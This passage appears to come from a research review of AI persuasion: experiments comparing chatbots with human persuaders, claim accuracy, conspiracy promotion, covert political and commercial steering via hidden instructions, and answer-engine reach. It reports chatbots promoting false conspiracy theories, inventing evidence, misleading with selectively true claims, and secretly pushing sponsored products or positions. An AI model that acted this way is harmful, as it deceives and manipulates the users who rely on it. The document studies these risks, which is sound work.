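Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. The first two experiments also estimated each human persuader's ability, and nobody reliably beat the AI's average.

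They then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made its messages about as short and slow as the debaters'. It normally answered within a second and wrote 294 words per message, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached group was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, rather than from a better sense of what will persuade people. Public chatbots have this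 advantage by default. Their operators could reduce it by making replies shorter and slower, but that would also make the products less useful.

### Many facts, and more false ones

The favoured explanation for these results is information density, the number of factual claims a persuader fits into a conversation. In the *Science* study, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. In the contest with experts, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

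This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because none of these studies varied only the number of claims. Slowing the AI down also made its messages shorter and gave people more time to think of objections. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts by forbidding the chatbot to use them, but Chen and colleagues point out that this may make a model worse at arguing in general.

Their own results are harder to fit with this explanation. The facts prompt cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, and conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. However, citing sources isn't quite the same as making many claims, and these ratings provide only correlations with persuasion, not evidence of what caused it. Supplying a lot of information is probably the main way chatbots change opinions, but telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

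The claims also have to be true for this to leave people better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which they validated against professionals, to assess 466,769 claims from their conversations. It rated 81% of them as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts and evidence, and in 78% with other prompts.
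- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.
- Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.3 points of persuasion to the open models and took 2.2 points off their accuracy.

The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

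The false claims seem to be a by-product of trying to persuade, not the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasive models also don't have to be less accurate. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, and training open models on successful past conversations improved their accuracy without making them less persuasive. Still, a company that tunes its chatbot to sell or campaign could spread a lot of misinformation without intending to deceive anyone.

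Readers' own judgment provides little protection against false claims. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

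Research on conspiracy theories directly tests whether chatbots are more persuasive when they argue for something true. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and included a follow-up two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to theories about events still in progress.

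The same kind of conversation can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) reports four studies in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. A fact-check classed 91% of these theories as false. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. There was no neutral group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

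The ordinary version of GPT-4o was no safer: it complied with 97% of the requests to promote a theory and raised belief by 11.9 points. A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points and left the chatbot nearly as good at reducing belief. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In most of the others, it still argued for the theory, using true statements chosen to give a false impression. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time could easily miss this.

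In the fourth study, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When they asked the models to promote a theory, belief in it rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. With GPT-5.2 it fell by 14 points, because the model mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Developers can evidently build capable models that resist such requests, but most of those in the study hadn't.

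Arguments for the truth had some advantages in these studies. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People were also more careful about what they would share. The proportion willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by at most about 9 points after they heard the case for it, depending on the model, and that rise could have been due to chance.

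Corrections worked too. In the first study, a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately and went to everyone the chatbot had misled, which will rarely happen when people get false answers at home.

Costello and colleagues told the models to mislead, so the study doesn't show how these chatbots normally answer. The results are most relevant to the risk that an operator steers the answers, because they show that changing the instructions can be enough to make a model that corrects false beliefs spread them instead. The participants were also all undecided, and firm sceptics may be harder to convince.

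### From opinions to actions

A few recent experiments have measured actions directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required them to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

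The chatbots that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so this result alone can't rule out a moderate link. But other results also suggest the link is weak. Prompting chatbots to give information about the issue had nearly three times the effect on support for the petition that other prompts had, yet produced no more signatures than they did. In the second experiment, giving information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, adding 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies added 23.7.

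One likely reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A chatbot can therefore affect an outcome by getting existing supporters to act, even if it changes few minds. A safety test that measures only opinions would miss this effect.

In one test in the contest with expert humans, participants talked with either an AI or a professional canvasser about Save the Children and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but giving up part of an unexpected pound is much easier than giving up savings.

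The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who re-rated their opinions after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new choice about donating. This fading limits the harm from opinions that people act on much later, such as a view about an election next year. It does less to limit harm from immediate decisions, because people don't get back money they have already given away when the effect fades.

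Commercial steering may be the most realistic of these tests, because companies have an obvious reason to do it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

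| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote, since moving from a search page to a chatbot alone made little difference. The labels barely helped, and the small drop could have been due to chance. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive but much harder to detect, with only 14.6% of people in that group noticing any bias. Participants scored an average of 9.5% on how accurately they named the promoted books, counting those who noticed nothing as zero.

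However, the choice didn't matter much to most participants. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the book, more than 60% in every group took the dollar. People who hardly mind which book they get are easy to steer, so the same chatbot might have less influence over the choice of a mortgage. But the experiment shows that an operator can change what people choose through recommendations alone, and that most won't notice.

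### What paid participants can show

Random assignment gives good evidence that the conversations caused these changes. An effect that is still detectable months later, or a petition signed with a real name, is hard to explain as people giving the answer they think a researcher wants. Participants in the *Science* study also seem to have been interested, since they stayed for seven exchanges on average when they could have left after two and still been paid.

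The experiments are much less informative about how often such persuasion happens. Researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot, whereas outside a study people can close the window, and they hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. Wardle (2026) notes that research on using chatbots to counter false beliefs has relied mostly on trials that treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) defines persuasion more broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships, skills that a single ten-minute chat hardly tests.

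The results could also understate the influence of an ordinary answer engine. Most of the experiments ask people to reconsider political views, which they may have held for years. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together often has no view to defend. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite research on persuasion by humans, which found that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. If the same is true of chatbots, a wrong answer to a factual question could change behaviour by far more than 10 points, but these experiments didn't test that.

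The effects of everyday use appear to be much smaller, at least for political persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that covertly argued for a position whenever the subject came up moved opinions about a tenth as far as a single openly persuasive conversation did.

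## How much of that persuasion remains in everyday use?

Only about a tenth of the effect remained in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion. People seldom give a chatbot a chance to persuade them about politics, and a brief political aside in a conversation about something else has little effect.

### The eight-week experiment

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search, voice and other features of the big commercial products. In the summer of 2026 they emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences from it. For the first four weeks everyone had an assistant with no instructions about the policy that the researchers planned to test, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it.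 The researchers then randomly divided the 3,160 active users into three groups:

- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person with no conditions.
- 632 people kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

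The hidden instruction told the assistant to raise universal basic income (UBI) only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and to make its case in a sentence or two. The assistant argued against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents. The researchers chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it is easy to mention when someone asks about jobs, bills or automation.

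Even so, the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up UBI, and mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations over the whole period. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in that group to see at least one mention, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and a set of suggested questions about money to its home page. All three groups got these features, and the share of the covert group that had seen a mention rose to 60% by the end.

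| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for the argued side on a $1,500 monthly UBI | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

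The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It was significant on the preregistered test (p = 0.025), but that test was one-sided, meaning it tested only for movement in the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign of one building up.

Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, so the hidden instruction changed users' view of the assistant more than their view of UBI. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that gave its assistant such an instruction would risk losing customers. However, the covert group didn't report less trust in the assistant during the experiment or send measurably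 fewer messages.

### Receiving and accepting a message

The researchers explain the gap using the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which divides persuasion into two steps. People must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. In the model of expected harm, receiving a message corresponds to exposure, and accepting it corresponds to the change in behaviour per exposure. A survey experiment guarantees the first step by paying people to have the conversation, so it measures only the second.

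The results of the field experiment give a rough idea of how much was lost at each step. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who saw the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people who did see the argument was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

The researchers' own unrounded estimate is 0.068, so people not receiving the message cut the average effect in half. But 0.068 is still less than a fifth of 0.36, so the greater loss came among people who received the message and weren't much persuaded by it.

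One likely reason is that the covert assistant said so little about UBI. When it did mention UBI, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information.

The effect is probably also smaller in everyday use because it fades. Among people who had a natural opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of seeing the argument was about 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still only two-fifths of the overt effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result because whether someone had a recent opening depended on their own behaviour.

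People who had more of these conversations weren't more persuaded. The researchers replayed each person's earlier chats with the hidden instruction switched on, to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, yet the effect on opinions was about the same in both groups. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that repetition adds to the effect, and it can't show what would happen after twenty such conversations.

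In a separate test, both models behind the assistant substantially changed paid participants' opinions on UBI when they discussed it directly. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, so the weak result wasn't due to the models being unable to persuade.

A hidden instruction can have a moderate effect when people spend a conversation on the subject, so secrecy doesn't seem to explain the difference either. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the researchers paid everyone to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The gap was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable at the end of the study.

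### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

For most of the year, few chatbot conversations are about elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, from one week in late September.

| Subject of the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% |
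| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% |

The third row amounts to about 25 conversations in the whole sample. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a different measure and found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, ranking 66th out of 189 topics. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

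The share rises sharply around elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting, around ten times the September figure. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reported a peak of just over 1% before that year's presidential election, but that figure also covered use by businesses and software developers, so the two aren't directly comparable.

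The share of people who ever discuss an election is higher than these figures, which count conversations. If each conversation has a 0.51% chance of being about elections, someone who has 50 conversations in a month has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.9949⁵⁰) of having at least one about elections. The true figure will be lower if a few enthusiasts account for most of the election talk. In the field experiment, mentions of UBI in 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of people.

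Some voters do rely heavily on chatbots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He gave it his principles and usual voting habits, and it compared the candidates on the issues he raised. When it found little about one Senate candidate's position on immigration, it reported that instead of attributing her party's usual views to her.

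The designer also called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that reinforces a voter's existing leaning, so people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". This kind of influence would barely show up in an experiment that measures whether people change sides.

Voters told NPR that they used chatbots for races with little news coverage, and Anthropic found that people who asked about judicial races or ballot measures were far more likely to want help comparing the options or choosing. A chatbot could have an unusually large effect in these obscure contests, because people often know little about the candidates and may vote before the effect has time to fade.

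### The sceptics' case

A campaign that wants to persuade voters with its own chatbot must first get them to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what this would cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two survey experiments with over 10,000 people, the Claude models of the time were about as persuasive as human-made videos. The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people to chat and compared them with unskippable YouTube adverts.

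| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The cost per vote is the cost per person divided by the effect, so for the first chatbot row it is $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74. On these numbers chatbots are cheaper, but they are hard to scale. The survey site had only about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a dollar, only 73 typed more than one message to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes.

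Even the lower price depends on assumptions that favour the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, in their calculation and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median, an advert would add 0.7 percentage points and a vote would cost $0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7. Newer chatbots are more persuasive, and in Chen and colleagues' later tests they were 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as campaign videos. That would narrow the gap between $7 and $48 but not close it.

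Research on ordinary campaigning also suggests the effects will be small. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments on political adverts and found small effects regardless of message, sender or audience. Velez and colleagues note that eight weeks of covert argument changed views of UBI about as much as adverts change how much people like a candidate.

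Felix Simon, a prominent sceptic, applies similar reasoning to elections as a whole. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argued that AI is unlikely to shape election results significantly in the near future, and that a steady loss of trust in institutions is the greater danger. Velez and colleagues cite a September 2026 essay by Simon, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, when they suggest that everyday use may offer few openings for persuasion.

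*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, which would keep exposure low. People who do raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and Velez and colleagues point out that their views tend to be the hardest to change. That argument is weaker for obscure elections, where even engaged voters may know nothing about the candidates.

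The sceptics' evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests, because Kalla co-wrote the field experiment, the cost estimates and the review of campaign contact. Kalla also co-wrote the study in which newer chatbots clearly outperformed campaign videos, so the group has published results on both sides. The 2024 evidence is also dated, because people now use chatbots more and the models are more persuasive.

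### What a more determined operator could do

The field experiment tested a restrained attempt at persuasion. A company could go further by telling its assistant to raise politics more often, argue at greater length or favour slanted sources when it searches the web. It could also train the model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues didn't do. In the largest survey experiment, such training made models up to 51% more persuasive. The same gain would raise the covert effect from 0.034 to about 0.051 standard deviations, which is still small. Training would make a bigger difference if it also taught the model to find more opportunities to persuade or keep people on the subject.

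But more forceful persuasion would be easier to detect. In the field experiment, people rated the overt assistant 1.55 standard deviations more likely than a neutral one to be trying to persuade them. For the covert assistant, the difference was 0.13. The researchers also gave a model the overt instruction and had it reply to the opening messages from 437 covert conversations. A separate AI, trained to predict which replies users prefer, scored the overt replies 0.41 standard deviations lower. An assistant that keeps changing the subject to politics, as xAI's Grok did in May 2025, soon attracts attention.

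Outside auditors could also detect a hidden instruction by sending a chatbot the same questions every week and checking whether its answers become more political. That would be harder if the operator targeted only certain users.

The experiment covered only one issue. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election, because people's views are firmer. A company might instead slant all its answers slightly to the left or right, which would create far more chances to persuade users but also give auditors more evidence to find.

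Opportunities for persuasion may also grow. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the covert arguments began, whereas some people have used ChatGPT for years and consult it about most of their decisions. The Election Day figures show that conversations about elections or voting can become about ten times as common within weeks.

The shortage of openings mainly limits persuasion that the user didn't ask for. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together has already raised the subject and wants an answer. The same is true of a shopper who asks for a recommendation, which helps explain why chatbots had such a large effect on people's choice of books. The field experiment therefore doesn't show that factual errors or commercial steering lose nine-tenths of their effect in everyday use.

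### From one percentage point to votes

Suppose 15 million voters use an assistant, and its operator secretly gives it the instruction from the field experiment before a referendum on UBI. If the result were the same 1-point shift, the number of votes changed would be

15,000,000 × 0.01 = 150,000

But the confidence interval for that shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 240,000 votes in the wrong direction to 555,000 in the intended one. It includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the instruction would change any votes. The clearer result on the opinion scale suggests that opinions moved somewhat, but people can move along the scale without changing which side they support.

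A larger experiment could settle the matter, but it would need about 19,000 people. The 1-point estimate had a standard error of 1.36 points. Cutting that to 0.5, so that a 1-point shift would stand out from chance, would take (1.36 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 7.4 times the 2,566 people who finished this one. The researchers had to invite almost five million voters to get that many. An effect large enough to decide a close election can therefore be too small for even an expensive study to detect.

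The figure of 150,000 is probably too high for an operator that wants one particular result. In the experiment, the assistant argued against each person's existing view, but an operator campaigning for UBI would gain nothing from users who already support it. If half of the 15 million do, the estimate falls to 75,000. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added economics features that nearly doubled the share who ever saw a mention of UBI. However, each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two, so 75,000 switched votes would change it by 150,000.

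### Warnings that weaken persuasion

A short warning can make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that AI models can sound confident while being wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable further effect.

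The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, which matters because a warning that put people off accurate answers could do more harm than good. But people read it immediately before a single conversation, and a permanent notice at the bottom of a chat window may work less well once they have seen it many times. Orchinik and Rand also note that their topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, and that the results might differ for factual beliefs.

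Participants in the field experiment had also received a mild warning in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. This may have weakened the covert arguments. But participants in the overt conversation had agreed to the same form, so the warning is unlikely to explain much of the tenfold gap.

A chatbot also persuades people less when they think it favours the party they oppose. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream economists on a subject such as rent control or trade deficits. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Some participants had first read that its training data leaned towards sources favoured by the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also showed a picture of OpenAI's chief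 executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It reduced persuasion by 28%, and a milder version reduced it by 23%.

People who saw the strongest version of the message still engaged with the chatbot, writing more and arguing back more. Such scrutiny could protect people from a misleading answer, but here it helped them keep their misconceptions. Among people who saw no message, 34.4% gave up their mistaken view entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest one. The messages also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots and their willingness to use AI to challenge their own opinions again. A politician who calls a chatbot biased can therefore weaken its influence whether its answers are true or false.

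## How many people do answer engines reach, and how do their answers affect them?

Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above some of its search results, reach more than 2.5 billion people a month, and ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion a week. Readers rarely open the sources an AI Overview cites. In one experiment, summaries that gave only one side of a health question moved people's attitudes towards that side, even though links on the same page covered both. The answers are usually right, but it is unclear whether they mislead people more or less often than ordinary search results.

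### Weekly and monthly users

Companies count their users over different periods, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

| Service | Users | Period | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Over 2.5 billion | Month | May 2026 |
| AI Mode, Google's conversational search | Over 1 billion | Month | May 2026 |
| Gemini app, Google's chatbot | 1 billion | Month | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Week | November 2026 |

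Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode in *I/O 2026* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives the Gemini app figure. The ChatGPT figure comes from Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, as reported in 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026). Fry said it had grown by about 200 million in 60 days.

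ChatGPT's count is weekly, and someone who opens it once a month appears in only about a quarter of weekly counts, so its monthly audience must be larger than 1.2 billion. The audiences overlap, since one person may use all four services. People choose to open ChatGPT, but Google shows them AI Overviews on the results page whether or not they asked for them, so its 2.5 billion may include many people who scroll past them. The EU counts average monthly users within the EU, and its stricter duties on search services start at 45 million.

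User counts also don't show how many answers people receive. ChatGPT has a smaller audience than AI Overviews but may answer as many search-type questions. Fry said that ChatGPT's search-type queries equal about 20% of Google's search volume. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day, so 20% would be roughly 2.7 billion a day. If AI Overviews appear on 18% of Google searches, they appear about 2.5 billion times a day.

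### How often an AI Overview appears

The 18% figure comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Other estimates differ widely. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) used a fixed list of queries in 243 countries and found that 67% of those run in the United States produced an AI answer in 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that only 13.7% of 55,393 trending American queries run in March and April 2026 produced an AI Overview.

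The gap is probably due mainly to the choice of queries. In the trending sample, 64.7% of queries phrased as questions produced an AI Overview, compared with 9.5% of the rest. Aral and colleagues drew partly on a collection of questions people typed into Google, while many trending searches are just a few keywords. The Chapekis sample is the closest to ordinary use, but it is the oldest, and Google has since expanded the feature.

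Exposure can also change quickly when the operator changes its policy. When Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025, the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. They link the rise to a change in American government policy, although the timing alone can't establish the cause. Only half of the Covid answers showed any references, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. Google seems more cautious about political subjects. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found markedly fewer AI Overviews on them, which limits the opportunities for AI Overviews to persuade people politically.

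### Chatbots as a source of news

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which surveyed people in dozens of countries, found that 10% use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is highest among the youngest adults (17%, compared with 5% of the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely.

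Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, but the share is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Some people may come to trust chatbots by using them, and others may use them because they already trusted them. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, so the chatbot's answers affect which other sources these users believe.

The survey also asked how often people click through to the original story. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. That makes chatbot users sound unusually incurious, but the percentages include people who don't use chatbots for news at all. Only 9% of respondents in those markets did, so the share among users is about

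4 ÷ 9 ≈ 44%

Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. It is also self-reported, and the institute warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds best.

### From a list of links to one answer

Google says it writes an answer to a search when a summary would add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in the quality, but it doesn't publish its criteria. To produce the answer, a version of its Gemini model uses Google's ranking system and database of facts to find relevant web pages, then selects material from them and condenses it into a short passage with links.

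Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that 29.8% of the websites cited in Google's AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of results for the same query. A website's ranking therefore doesn't reliably predict whether Google will use it in an answer.

An answer engine can hide disagreement between pages when it condenses them into one answer. When someone asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, according to a newspaper report from the following day. The answer linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Someone who read the Wikipedia page carefully would have had reason to doubt the date, but the AI Overview gave only 1987.

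The reader also loses clues about where the information came from. A list of results shows the name of a travel blog or a national newspaper beside its claim, which helps people judge how much to trust it. A summary combines claims from both in one paragraph, in the same confident tone. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may not show any sources until the user taps "Show more". A list of links also makes people choose what to read, and they may notice as they do so that two headlines conflict. People given a written answer can stop before comparing headlines, so they may miss the conflict.

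Aral and colleagues measured part of this loss. Across 2.8 million search results, AI answers contained less varied information than traditional results in every category of query. The difference remained after one model reworded a quarter of the results, which suggests that it wasn't only due to writing style. AI answers also linked less often to rarely visited websites.

Aral and colleagues found that AI answers cited more low-credibility sources than traditional search, but Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found the opposite for Google's AI Overviews. The first team sorted websites into broad classes of credibility, while the second gave each one a numerical score, which can distinguish a careful newspaper from a partisan one in the same class. The teams also used different queries about a year apart, and Google may have improved its selection of sources between the studies. The later study used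 the finer measure, but neither is conclusive.

### What a one-sided summary does

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how much an AI summary affects people's attitudes beyond the effect of the search results themselves. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the 12 results on each page described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some people saw only these results. Others also saw a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

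The summaries contained only information already in the results. Even so, the benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable. These effects are about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income. Reading a summary took much less time than that conversation, since the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes.

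The harm summaries also changed what people said they would do (by 0.35 points) and which policies they supported (by 0.34 points). The benefit summaries had smaller effects on both, and those effects could have been due to chance. Placement mattered less than whether there was a summary. Harm summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes by about a quarter of a point more than those in the middle, but position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

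People who trusted AI more were generally more affected. If the same is true outside the experiment, chatbots may have the most influence on the people who use them most, because regular users also trust AI more. But the researchers couldn't assign trust at random, so some other difference between trusting and sceptical people might explain the result. Benefit summaries were also more persuasive among people who knew less about the subject.

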